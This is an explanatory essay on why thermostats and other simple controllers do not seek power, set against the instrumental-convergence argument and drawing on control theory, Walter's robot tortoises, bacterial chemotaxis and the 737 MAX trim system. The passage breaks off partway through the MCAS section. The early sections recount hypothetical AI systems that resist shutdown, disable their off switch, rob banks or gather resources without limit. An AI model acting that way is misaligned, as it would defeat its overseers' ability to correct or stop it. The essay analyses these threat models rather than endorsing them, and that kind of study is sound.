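# Why Setpoint Controllers Do Not Seek Power: Action Spaces, Planning and Goals

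## The argument about thermostats and power-seeking

A setpoint controller measures the gap between some quantity and a chosen value, the setpoint, and issues commands that shrink the gap. A household thermostat is an everyday example. If it is set to 20 °C, it turns the heater on when the air is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough.

A controller acts on the world through its actuator, which for a thermostat is the heater. The thermostat's action space, the set of commands it can issue, contains only on and off. Its reach is how much of the world those commands can change, which is separate from the size of the action space. A thermostat can affect a room and a fuel bill, while a detonator with an action space no larger can affect much more.

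Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, options or control because they serve many possible goals. Thermostats don't do this, even though they need electricity to hold a room at any temperature. They do not stockpile batteries or stop people from switching them off. In a well-known argument in AI safety (the field that studies how AI systems might do serious harm, and how to prevent it), power-seeking seems to follow from little more than having a goal. If a goal were enough, thermostats should seek power too, so we need to explain why they don't.

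### Instrumental convergence

The argument begins with *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out to refute the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. His stock example is a robot that plays chess. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from the year before, that the robot plays no more chess once somebody has turned it off. Any action that lets this happen therefore scores very low by the robot's own measure, so the robot will act to prevent it. A similar argument applies to space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with "almost all goals". In Omohundro's later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot also wants money for chess books and tutors, which leads it to rob banks.

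The robot in this story pursues money and survival only as instrumental subgoals, which are states that a system brings about because they help it reach a further goal.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises the chance of realising the agent's goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, quote a slightly different wording that refers to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The added word "situated" hints that an agent needs surroundings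 it can act on.

Omohundro had called the subgoals "drives", but Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return serves nearly everything a person wants, yet nobody has a drive to do it. An agent forms such subgoals by working out what would help it achieve its goals, so a thermostat, which works nothing out, cannot form them.

Neither man claimed that every goal-directed object seeks power. Omohundro wrote of "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" and of tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted", but these qualifications exclude little. In the talk, he applied his claim to all the systems that speakers had discussed at the conference, on the assumption that learning and self-improvement would lead them towards a common architecture. He named one cognitive condition there, saying that a system will want to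 make its goals explicit if it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He applied this condition to clarifying goals and not to survival, though it is hard to see how the survival argument could work without it. The 2013 version describes a "rational system" that maximises expected utility. Such a system scores each possible outcome, weights the scores by probability and takes the action with the best total. A chess robot of that kind has to compare a future in which somebody unplugs it with one in which nobody does.

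Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He writes mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence because an agent becomes more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons as its intelligence grows. His argument for self-preservation starts from a goal "that extends some way into the future". He also acknowledges that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that trying isn't worthwhile.

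People who repeat the argument tend to leave out its qualifications. An article in Scientific American attributes "a wish to preserve its own existence" to any machine with a specific purpose, then describes a robot that disables its own off switch after being sent to fetch coffee. Read literally, the claim is false, because a thermostat has a specific purpose and no such wish.

### The argument in steps

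Laid out in full, the thermostat argument runs as follows.

1. A room thermostat has a goal, at least in the sense that it brings the room to the setpoint and brings it back after a disturbance.
2. A secure electricity supply, and nobody switching it off, would help it to hold the setpoint.
3. Even so, a room thermostat does not seek power.
4. What it lacks is any command that reaches resources or its own switch, a model in which their usefulness would show up, and a search that would find them.
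5. So a goal alone is not enough for power-seeking.

Steps 1 and 3 together imply step 5, since one object that has a goal and does not seek power is enough. Step 2 rules out the trivial explanation that a thermostat would have no use for power. Step 4 is a proposed explanation of why thermostats do not seek power, and it is the step that could turn out to be wrong.

Step 1 is the easiest to attack. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that no existing AI program has goals. The designers have goals, and the program runs through a search space they defined. Talking about the program's own goals is at best a useful way of speaking. If that is true of chess programs, it is surely true of thermostats, and then the thermostat can't be an exception to a claim about systems with goals.

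Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts raises a milder doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) ("x-risk" is existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). She observes that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She puts a thermostat at one end of a spectrum, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and one that also controls the windows. The system at the far end keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Near the thermostat's end, she imagines a machine made entirely of if-then reflexes, which might tidy a house reliably but never find a new way to do it.

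So "goal" in step 1 must have the weak sense of a dependable tendency towards an outcome. That is enough to refute the claim that any machine with a purpose will seek power. It doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which concerns agents that reason from ends to means, but it does raise the question of which of his qualifications excludes thermostats.

A different objection to step 2 is that the thermostat may be harmless because its goal, 20 °C in one room, is so modest and can be fully met. The modesty of the setpoint cannot be the whole explanation if the thought experiments of Bostrom and Grace are coherent, though nobody has observed the systems they describe. Bostrom, who was not discussing thermostats, argued that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it has 32, provided that doing so sacrificed nothing it cares about. A superintelligence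 that cared only about one small volume of space could still use the rest of the cosmos to compute better plans for that volume and to build defences around it. Grace's mining empire illustrates the same point, since the goal is the same room temperature at both ends of her spectrum.

Step 4 uses three terms. A world model is stored information that a system can use to predict the results of actions it has not yet taken. Planning is choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. Trial-and-error search is a simpler way to find useful behaviour, in which variants are tried and those that score well are kept, without predicting anything. An ordinary room thermostat has none of the three, since it only compares the room's temperature with the setpoint and acts on the difference.

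Ordinary language partly reflects the difference between controllers and planners. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the systems that raise the worry about power-seeking in terms of making and executing plans based on models of the world. He explained in a footnote that it is tempting to say loosely that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the house at a certain temperature, but less tempting to say that it is "planning" to do so. The footnote is evidence about how people talk, not about mechanisms. The main text makes the same distinction, separating thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires from the game-playing program AlphaGo.

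The Utrecht post makes an earlier version of step 4's point about reach. It mainly argues that a chess program cannot pursue its goal by stealing computers, however much computing power it has, because its designers defined the goal and the search within the game of chess. Responsible Intelligent Systems also concedes that this would change if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people. Nobody should then be surprised if the drone killed its opponent.

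The thermostat is in one respect a clearer example than the chess program. The post can argue that the chess program's goal has no meaning outside the board, so nothing outside the board could be a means to it. A thermostat's setpoint is about the temperature of a real room, so real resources, such as a spare battery, would help maintain it, but the thermostat has no way to find or use them.

A formal version of instrumental convergence shows where these lacks fit in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent in a universe divided into regions. The resources it holds at each moment fix which actions it can take in each region. A sequence of actions is feasible if the agent has the resources for every step, and the agent A takes the feasible sequence whose final state has the highest utility U:

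A = argmax U(a), over all sequences a in Feasible

Extra resources can only add to the agent's options, so it will take any action that enlarges its pool of resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. A thermostat's available actions determine what goes into Feasible, and if no sequence of "on" and "off" enlarges its pool, the conclusion about resources does not apply. Using "argmax" also presupposes a world model and a search, because it assumes that the agent knows what every sequence leads to and overlooks none. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explicitly describe what a powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it", but whether a thermostat could find a way is most of the question.

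### From "not enough" to "precondition"

The five steps do not establish the further claim that reach and planning, rather than goals, are the real precondition of power-seeking, although that claim may be true.

The thermostat has a goal, so it cannot be used to show that power-seeking doesn't require one. Power-seeking may require a goal as well as a broad action space and planning, or a goal in some richer sense than a setpoint. The thermostat also has no relevant commands, no model, no search and no concern for the future, so it is poor evidence about which of these absences keeps it harmless.

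Planning might not be needed either. A designer or evolution can build helpful behaviour into a system, so that the system doesn't have to find it. A manufacturer who fits a thermostat with a backup battery secures its power supply without any planning by the thermostat. Pathogens and computer viruses also persist and spread without planning to. Carlsmith mentions them as a closer analogy to power-seeking agents than nuclear contamination is, but denies that they have the relevant kind of agency. Whether such behaviour counts as power-seeking depends on the "because" in the definition, that is, on whether the system keeps the resource because the resource serves its goals.

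Separating the candidates takes systems that have some of what the thermostat lacks and not the rest. They can differ on four factors.

Systems differ in their reach, their world models and how they search. Reach varies independently of planning. On Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions may still be a planner, since planning requires no particular opportunities for action. The scope of a world model matters as well as its presence. AlphaGo predicts many moves ahead, but its model covers only a Go board and does not include an off switch. A system may not search at all, may search by trial and error, or may compare predicted consequences.

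The last factor is the horizon, which is how far into the future an agent counts the consequences of an action when choosing it. Grace gives the example of a chess player whose clock is running. If the player cares most about this game, leaving to gather resources for playing better later would be a mistake. Turner and colleagues make the link between the horizon and power-seeking precise. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible goals. If every state carries a random reward between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, which include many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions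 make it optimal to steer towards states with more options. In their example, the right-hand of two branches offers more options. But if the agent counts only the reward of the next state, and the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the two branches are equally likely to be the best choice, because the extra options only come after that state.

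## A room thermostat and a PID loop

The simplest room thermostats use on/off control. They turn the heater on when the air falls below one temperature, say 19.5 °C, and off when it rises above a slightly higher one, say 20.5 °C. Between the two, they leave the heater as it was, because with a single threshold it would switch on and off every few seconds. The room's temperature therefore drifts up and down around 20 °C instead of settling there.

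A room thermostat works with very little information. Richard Kennaway, in a comment on the LessWrong post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that it senses only the temperature and needs no figure for the heater's output. If somebody installed a heater twice as powerful, the thermostat would work as before, and the room would also stay warm in colder weather.

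### The PID law

Many controllers can do better because their output is a quantity rather than a switch. The standard type is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint to get the error, e, and computes its command, u, from the formula

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers, known as gains, which an engineer picks to suit the room and the heater.

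The proportional term, Kp·e, depends on the present error, so doubling the error doubles the term's contribution to the heat. The integral term, Ki·∫e dt, adds up past error over time. An error of 2 °C lasting three hours adds 6 degree-hours to the integral, and the term keeps growing as long as the room is too cold. The derivative term, Kd·de/dt, depends on how fast the error is changing. When the room is warming quickly, this term is negative and reduces the heat before the room overshoots.

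The derivative term is the closest the formula comes to looking ahead. If the error e keeps changing at its present rate, it will be e + T·de/dt after a time T. When T = Kd/Kp, the proportional and derivative terms add up to Kp times that forecast. But the forecast only extrapolates one measured quantity in a straight line and ignores what the heater is about to do. Because the controller makes a single forecast, it has no alternatives to compare and is not planning.

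Suppose a room is at 18 °C, the setpoint is 20 °C, and the heater can deliver up to 2 kW. The controller has a proportional gain Kp of 0.5 kW/°C, an integral gain Ki of 0.1 kW/(°C·h), and no derivative term. The error is 2 °C and the integral starts at zero, so the first command is 0.5 × 2 = 1 kW.

Suppose the air outside is at 8 °C and the room loses 0.1 kW for every degree by which it is warmer than that. At 18 °C the room loses 1 kW, which is exactly what the heater supplies. With the proportional term alone, the room would stay at 18 °C, because that term supplies heat only while there is an error. The integral term warms the room further by adding 0.2 kW for every hour at an error of 2 °C. The system settles only when the error is zero. The room then needs 1.2 kW, and the integral term supplies all of it, having accumulated a net 12 degree-hours of error.

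### A tripped breaker

If the breaker instead trips at the start, the heater loses power while the controller keeps running on a battery. Over the next 10 hours the room cools, and the error averages 5 °C. The integral reaches 50 degree-hours, so the integral term alone comes to 5 kW, two and a half times the heater's maximum output. Apart from this growing number, the controller behaves as it did before.

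Engineers call this integral windup, and it causes trouble mainly after somebody resets the breaker. The heater then runs at full power. By the time the room is back at 20 °C, the integral term is above 5 kW, because every hour below the setpoint has added to it, and only time above the setpoint reduces it. At 22 °C, the proportional term subtracts 1 kW from the command and the integral term falls by 0.2 kW an hour. The room would have to spend at least 10 hours at that temperature before the command dropped below the heater's maximum. A common remedy is to stop the integration whenever the command exceeds what the heater can deliver. An engineer who foresaw the problem has to supply that rule, because the PID law gives the controller no way to derive it.

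The formula also shows why no error, however large, can produce a new kind of action. The right-hand side adds three quantities in kilowatts, so the result is always in kilowatts, and the heater limits it to between 0 and 2 kW. An error of 500 °C would give a bigger sum than an error of 5 °C, but the sum would still only set the heater's power and could not make the controller reset a breaker.

The error carries no information about its cause. A tripped breaker and a burnt-out heating element would let the room cool in the same way, so the controller would issue the same sequence of commands, even though one fault requires someone to reset the breaker and the other requires a new heater.

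Some PID controllers tune themselves. Kennaway looked into how they do it and found only methods that inject test signals and adjust the gains according to the measured result. This is trial-and-error search, but it varies only the three gains, and whatever their values, the controller's output is still a heating power in kilowatts.

### Changing what the heater does

Step 1 of the thermostat argument relies on the thermostat having a goal, at least in a weak sense. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for agency, which is a stronger property. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

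Their main example is a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares and can try to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it tries to go left.

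Kenton and colleagues then consider altering a heater so that it cools the room. An installed thermostat does not adapt to this change. In the example above, the 1 kW command at 18 °C would now remove heat from the room, so the error would grow and the command would rise to its 2 kW limit as the room got colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by their definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

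They treat reinforcement learning, which shapes a program's behaviour through rewards, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the learned policy in general is not, because it stays fixed after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Applying this to step 1 attributes most of the goal to the designers, along with the foresight behind any backup battery. The Utrecht post on chess programs also attributed the goals to the designers, but its argument was partly about how to use the word "goal". Kenton and colleagues offer an experiment whose result could support or contradict that attribution.

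Passing Kenton and colleagues' test does not show that a system seeks power. An engineer could add a routine that reverses the thermostat's output whenever heating seems to make the room colder. The thermostat would then adapt to a heater altered to cool the room, but it would still do nothing about a tripped breaker. Adapting doesn't require a world model, since they allow the mouse in their example to learn about a change from repeated trials.

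*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a different limit to feedback control. Feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour relative to an active target, but not which of several possible targets should matter or whether to act at all. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments, but it fits the thermostat, which never has to choose a target because its user sets the only one.

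### Whether every good controller contains a model

According to step 4, a thermostat has no world model. But a well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, seems to prove that every good controller has one. Conant and Ashby (1970) state the claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) still builds on the theorem and uses a thermostat as an illustration. A thermostat can keep a room comfortable for years, so it looks like a good regulator, and if the 1970 title is right, step 4 is wrong.

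Conant and Ashby consider a system with events S, a regulator with responses R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. For a heated room, S could be the weather, R the heater's output and Z the indoor temperature. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators produces events R that are a function of the events S.

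Suppose that a regulator sometimes answers the same event s with responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not one of the best. All the responses that a best regulator gives to s must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing one of these responses for each s leaves the outcomes unchanged and gives a function from S to R.

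In this theorem, a "model" is only a function that pairs conditions with responses. For the room above, with a heater that responds to an outdoor thermometer, the function would be a rule such as "at 8 °C outside give 1.2 kW, at 14 °C give 0.6 kW". The rule does not include what the room temperature would be if the heater gave a different output.

The title also overstates what the proof shows. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators may do equally well without being models, and described those as "unnecessarily complex". Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F would count as a good regulator. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* credits this example to a writer named Scholten. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets the theorem aside for neural networks, partly because the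 theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

The philosophical objection is that the definition of a model is too broad. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of any variable, including the hole's position, so by the theorem's definition the putter is a model of the hole's position.

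It is unclear whether the theorem covers thermostats. Kennaway argued that it does not, because the theorem describes a regulator that responds to the disturbance, whereas a thermostat senses only the outcome. The post's author replied that one can divide the feedback loop into time steps and link a series of the theorem's diagrams. Kennaway rejected this because a room thermostat works in continuous time.

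Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". The regulator can respond only after an error has occurred, so some variation always remains. They compared it with the way a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but nerves in the skin normally detect cold air first, and the body responds before the blood temperature drops. They held that the theorem also applies to regulation by error, though in a weaker sense of "model".

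### What the integral term models

The internal model principle is a more rigorous result. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in *The Internal Model Principle for Linear Multivariable Regulators*, and also wrote about it in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). They proved that a controller can cancel the effect of outside signals, and keep doing so after small changes in the system, only if it uses feedback of the regulated quantity and has, inside the feedback loop, a copy of the dynamics that generate those signals.

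A PID loop contains such a copy. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives the integral term as a familiar example for a reference value that jumps to a new level and stays there. The integral term handles a steady disturbance in the same way. In the room example, the proportional term alone left the room 2 °C too cold. Ten times the gain would shrink the error to about 0.24 °C, but no finite gain would remove it. The integral term removes it, even if the house loses more heat than the engineer assumed.

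In steady weather, the disturbance d is constant, so dd/dt = 0. The integral term I copies this behavior, because it follows dI/dt = Ki·e, which becomes dI/dt = 0 once the error e is zero. The controller's "model" of the outside world is therefore the rule that the disturbance stays constant, plus one stored number, 1.2 kW. If the outdoor temperature drops from 8 °C to 3 °C and stays there, the stored number rises to 1.7 kW. If the outdoor temperature instead falls steadily by 1 °C an hour, the rule is wrong, and the room settles 1 °C below the setpoint for as long as the heater can keep up. Removing that error would require a second integrator, and cancelling a daily cycle would require an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

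This model can't be used to predict the effects of other actions, because the integral term can settle at the same number in rooms that respond differently to the heater. In the example, a steady 1.5 kW would warm the room to 23 °C. A draughtier room that loses 0.2 kW per degree, on a day when it is 14 °C outside, also needs 1.2 kW to stay at 20 °C, so the integral term settles at the same number. But a steady 1.5 kW would warm this room only to 21.5 °C.

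*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reviews the principle's assumptions. The environment that the controller models evolves independently, and neither the controller nor the room can influence it. Wonham compares the environment to an orchestra, and the controller and the thing it controls to "an attentive but passive audience". Because the controller's model covers only what its actions cannot change, the model does not predict the results of those actions.

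Baltieri and colleagues also prove that an internal model of this sort corresponds to a special case of Bayesian filtering, in which a system updates its beliefs about a hidden state as observations arrive. In this special case, the beliefs change in step with the environment, but they would have changed in the same way whatever the system observed. This is because, as the Alignment Forum post *The Internal Model Principle* explains, the error signal is zero while the system is on target, so the controller receives nothing from outside and its next state depends only on its present one.

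An on/off thermostat doesn't meet that condition, because its switching depends on the room temperature even when the room is warm enough. Wonham mentioned on/off ("bang-bang") control only as a setting to which his scheme might extend. He also wrote that the principle, as he stated it, "crudely represents only a primitive 'intelligence'", and left questions of learning and problem-solving open.

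Thobani argues that even this stronger notion of a model is too permissive. On a bicycle with front suspension, for example, the terrain under the wheel can be treated as the environment and the suspension spring as the controller. Each ground height gives the spring a different length, so the spring's states mirror the terrain's, but the spring doesn't model anything in the ordinary sense. Thobani would require a model to make predictions that represent things in the target system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. This is close to the sense of "world model" in step 4, and the integral term doesn't qualify.

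### Repairs of the good regulator theorem

Several people have tried to prove a result closer to the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility and allows the regulator to have imperfect knowledge of the system. A later theorem derives a predictive world model, but for agents that can achieve many different goals, and a thermostat has only one.

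Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, starts from the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a monotonous record has low complexity. A regulator is good in Ruffini's sense if the record of the world's output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off. The size of the improvement is

Δ = K(output with the regulator off) − K(output with the regulator on)

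Ruffini proves that the probability of a particular world W and regulator R, given the regulated output, is at most C·2^M·2^(−Δ). C is a constant, and M is the number of bits by which knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. When Δ is large, the regulator is therefore very unlikely to carry little information about the world.

A thermostat could satisfy this definition. If an engineer chose the gains to suit a particular house, the gains carry some information about that house, and Ruffini does not require a model to be a working copy of the world. He also infers that a regulator behaves as if it minimised the length of the shortest description of the output, which he takes to suggest a planner. But this "as if" applies to the actual episode. A PID formula can also behave as if it minimised something, even though it compares no alternatives.

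Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that applies to every good regulator, thermostats included. They begin with a set of good states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. A device regulates successfully if some collection of joint states of device and environment lies within the good set, and the two never leave that collection once they are in it. For each internal state of the device, an observer can then attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the collection pairs with that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently as the device acts and receives sensor readings.

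They stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the device, and that it can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in.

An on/off thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. If its only internal states are "heater on" and "heater off", an observer can attribute just two beliefs to it. Neither allows for a tripped breaker. In winter an unheated room soon leaves the good range, so the states from which the observer derives the beliefs cannot include any with a tripped breaker.

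A device with many more internal states would still not need a model that it could use for planning. For the attributed beliefs to be consistent, the device's belief after an action must include every state of the environment that could have followed from that action, given the resulting sensor reading. This condition applies only to the action taken, so an observer could change the model's predictions for all the actions that the device does not take in its present state without making the beliefs less consistent. A planner has to compare those predictions before it acts.

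## Recharging robots and an aircraft trim system

Some machines and organisms with controls about as simple as a thermostat's behave as if they were looking after their energy supplies, and one aircraft system behaved as if it were resisting correction. If any of them found that behaviour on its own, step 4 is wrong about what a system needs to seek power.

### Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949. He called them tortoises. They were unreliable, according to The Grey Walter Online Archive, and in 1951 his technician, Bunny Warren, built six better ones. Walter wanted to test whether complex behaviour could come from a few richly connected parts instead of a great many.

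*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists the parts as two receptors, two "nerve cells" and two effectors. One receptor was a photoelectric cell on the steering column, which always faced the same way as the front driving wheel. The other was a switch that closed when an obstacle or a slope displaced the shell. The nerve cells were vacuum tubes that amplified the photoelectric cell's signal, and each tube operated a relay (an electrical switch). The effectors were two motors, one to drive the front wheel and one to steer it.

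*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) gives the state of the relays and motors at each level of light:

| Light on the cell | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate | on | on | full speed | off |
| Bright | off | on | full speed | half speed |

In the dark, the front wheel kept steering around as it drove, so the tortoise moved in loops while the photoelectric cell scanned the room. When the cell picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove at full speed. It was usually a little off course and soon lost the light, which started the scanning again. Each repetition brought it closer to the right heading.

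Halving the distance to a lamp makes its light four times as intense. A moderate light could switch a relay only after both tubes had amplified the signal, but a bright light could do so after one. The bright light therefore turned the steering motor back on, and the tortoise veered away. In operating notes from about 1960, printed in full in Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots*, Walter wrote that the machine "seeks an optimum light, not a maximum". He gave the thermostat as a simpler example of the same negative feedback.

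The shell switch overrode all of this. It connected the output of the second tube to the input of the first, so the two tubes oscillated about once a second and stopped responding to light. The tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it was clear of the obstacle.

The recharging scheme relied on a side effect of the circuit. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less, so a lamp that would have repelled a freshly charged tortoise could no longer switch the first relay, and the tortoise drove up to it. According to a photograph caption from the University of the West of England (UWE), Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger in a hutch and fixed the charger's terminals to contacts on the floor. A tortoise with a low battery was supposed to enter and stay until its battery was full, when the lamp would repel it again and it would leave.

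K. H. Fletcher gave a different explanation in a 1951 magazine article. He thought a weak battery might not run the steering motor, so the tortoise would fail to turn away from the lamp. Either mechanism would take the tortoise into the hutch.

It is doubtful whether the full cycle ever worked. Holland found no record of it succeeding, and Walter admitted that most tortoises, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". Photographs show Elsie entering the lit hutch, but this is evidence only of attraction to light. A BBC newsreel claimed that Elsie ran home when the robot's batteries began to fail, but Holland concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled its steering for the final sequence to produce a straight path. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* reports that neither a restored tortoise from 1951 nor the modern replicas have shown the low-battery response, though it suggests that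 fine adjustment might produce it. The lamp eventually set the first hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement.

### Who found the charger?

Even if the scheme had worked every time, the tortoise would not have discovered that the hutch was useful. Walter worked out how a draining battery would change the tortoise's response to light, and he put a charger where that response would lead it. Returning to the hutch was therefore a built-in means, which comes from a designer or from evolution. A discovered means is one that the system finds by planning or by trial-and-error search. A thermostat's backup battery is also a built-in means, but it doesn't look like a search for power because the thermostat doesn't move.

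One way to tell the two apart is to change the surroundings so that the old behaviour stops helping. If somebody moved the charger to a dark corner and left the lamp where it was, a tortoise with a low battery would still drive to the lamp and run flat there, because its circuit doesn't register whether approaching a light has led to a charge. A manuscript from Walter's institute describes a tortoise circling between two candles, neither of which could recharge it, until something else attracts it or it "perishes for want of nourishment".

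This test can mislead, because a system that once discovered a means may keep using it out of habit after it has stopped working, and a system that searches by trial and error may need many attempts to find a replacement. It also helps to know how the system works and how it came to behave as it does. For the tortoise, the circuit diagram is enough to answer the question.

Walter also built a learning circuit called CORA, short for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. Boden explains in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that a tortoise with CORA and a sound sensor would learn to approach when it heard a whistle, if the whistle had repeatedly come just before a flash of light. That is a small step towards discovery, since nobody wired the whistle to the motors. But the circuit could only attach an existing response to a new signal, not invent a new action, and it associated the whistle with light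 rather than with a full battery.

Behaviour can also look purposeful when neither the designer nor the machine has identified a use for it. Walter described a tortoise heading for a lamp across a floor scattered with light obstacles. It butted them aside as it wandered, and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall. Walter attributed this apparent tidying to the interaction of elementary reflexes, though an observer might infer that the tortoise was clearing the floor to make later trips easier.

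### Bacteria that swim towards food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has even fewer actions available than the tortoise. It can run, swimming roughly straight for about a second, or tumble, which leaves it pointing in a new and mostly random direction. It cannot steer towards food, but it can move towards higher concentrations of sugar or amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis, by tumbling less often while the concentration is rising, so that runs in a good direction last longer.

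Receptors on the cell control how often it tumbles. High receptor activity, A, makes tumbling more frequent, and an attractive chemical lowers the activity. The cell then slowly compensates by attaching small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which raises their activity again. In a simplified model, one enzyme adds tags at a constant rate V, while another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate B·A. The number of tags, m, therefore changes according to

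dm/dt = V − B·A

The tagging stops changing only when A = V/B, whatever the attractant concentration. V/B is the setpoint, and m adds up past error like the integral term of a PID controller. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues (2000), in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis through Integral Feedback Control*, identified this structure in an existing model of chemotaxis. They argued that it explains why the tumbling rate returns precisely to its old level after the concentration changes, even when enzyme amounts vary.

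The setpoint is a level of receptor activity, not an amount of food. In an evenly mixed solution, the cell eventually tumbles at the same rate whether the solution is rich or poor. It climbs a gradient because its integral feedback cannot keep up with the rising concentration. While the cell swims up the gradient, its receptor activity stays below V/B, much as the room with the PID controller stayed below its setpoint while the outdoor temperature kept falling. This remaining error makes the runs longer.

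The cell does search by a kind of trial and error, trying directions at random and persisting with the ones that go well. This search finds places, but it doesn't change the rule the cell uses to find them. That rule came from evolution, so moving towards food is a means built into the cell, much as most of a thermostat's goal-directedness came from its designers.

Julius Adler's experiments on bacteria were equivalent to moving the charger away from the lamp. *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can barely use as food and ignores others that it uses readily. Mutants that could no longer consume a sugar could still be attracted to it. The bacteria were therefore responding to what their receptors detected, whether or not it fed them. In nature, the chemicals that attract them are usually food, which is enough for evolution to favour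 this response.

### An aircraft system that repeated its command

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines made the control column too light to meet certification rules. Boeing therefore added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

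The original MCAS read the angle of attack from one sensor at a time. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt this movement and reverse it with the electric trim switches on their control columns. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS repeated the command if the sensor still showed a high angle.

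MCAS triggered a movement when a reading crossed a threshold. Unlike the PID controller's setpoint loop, it had no target angle of attack to hold, and it did not calculate an error and scale its response to match.

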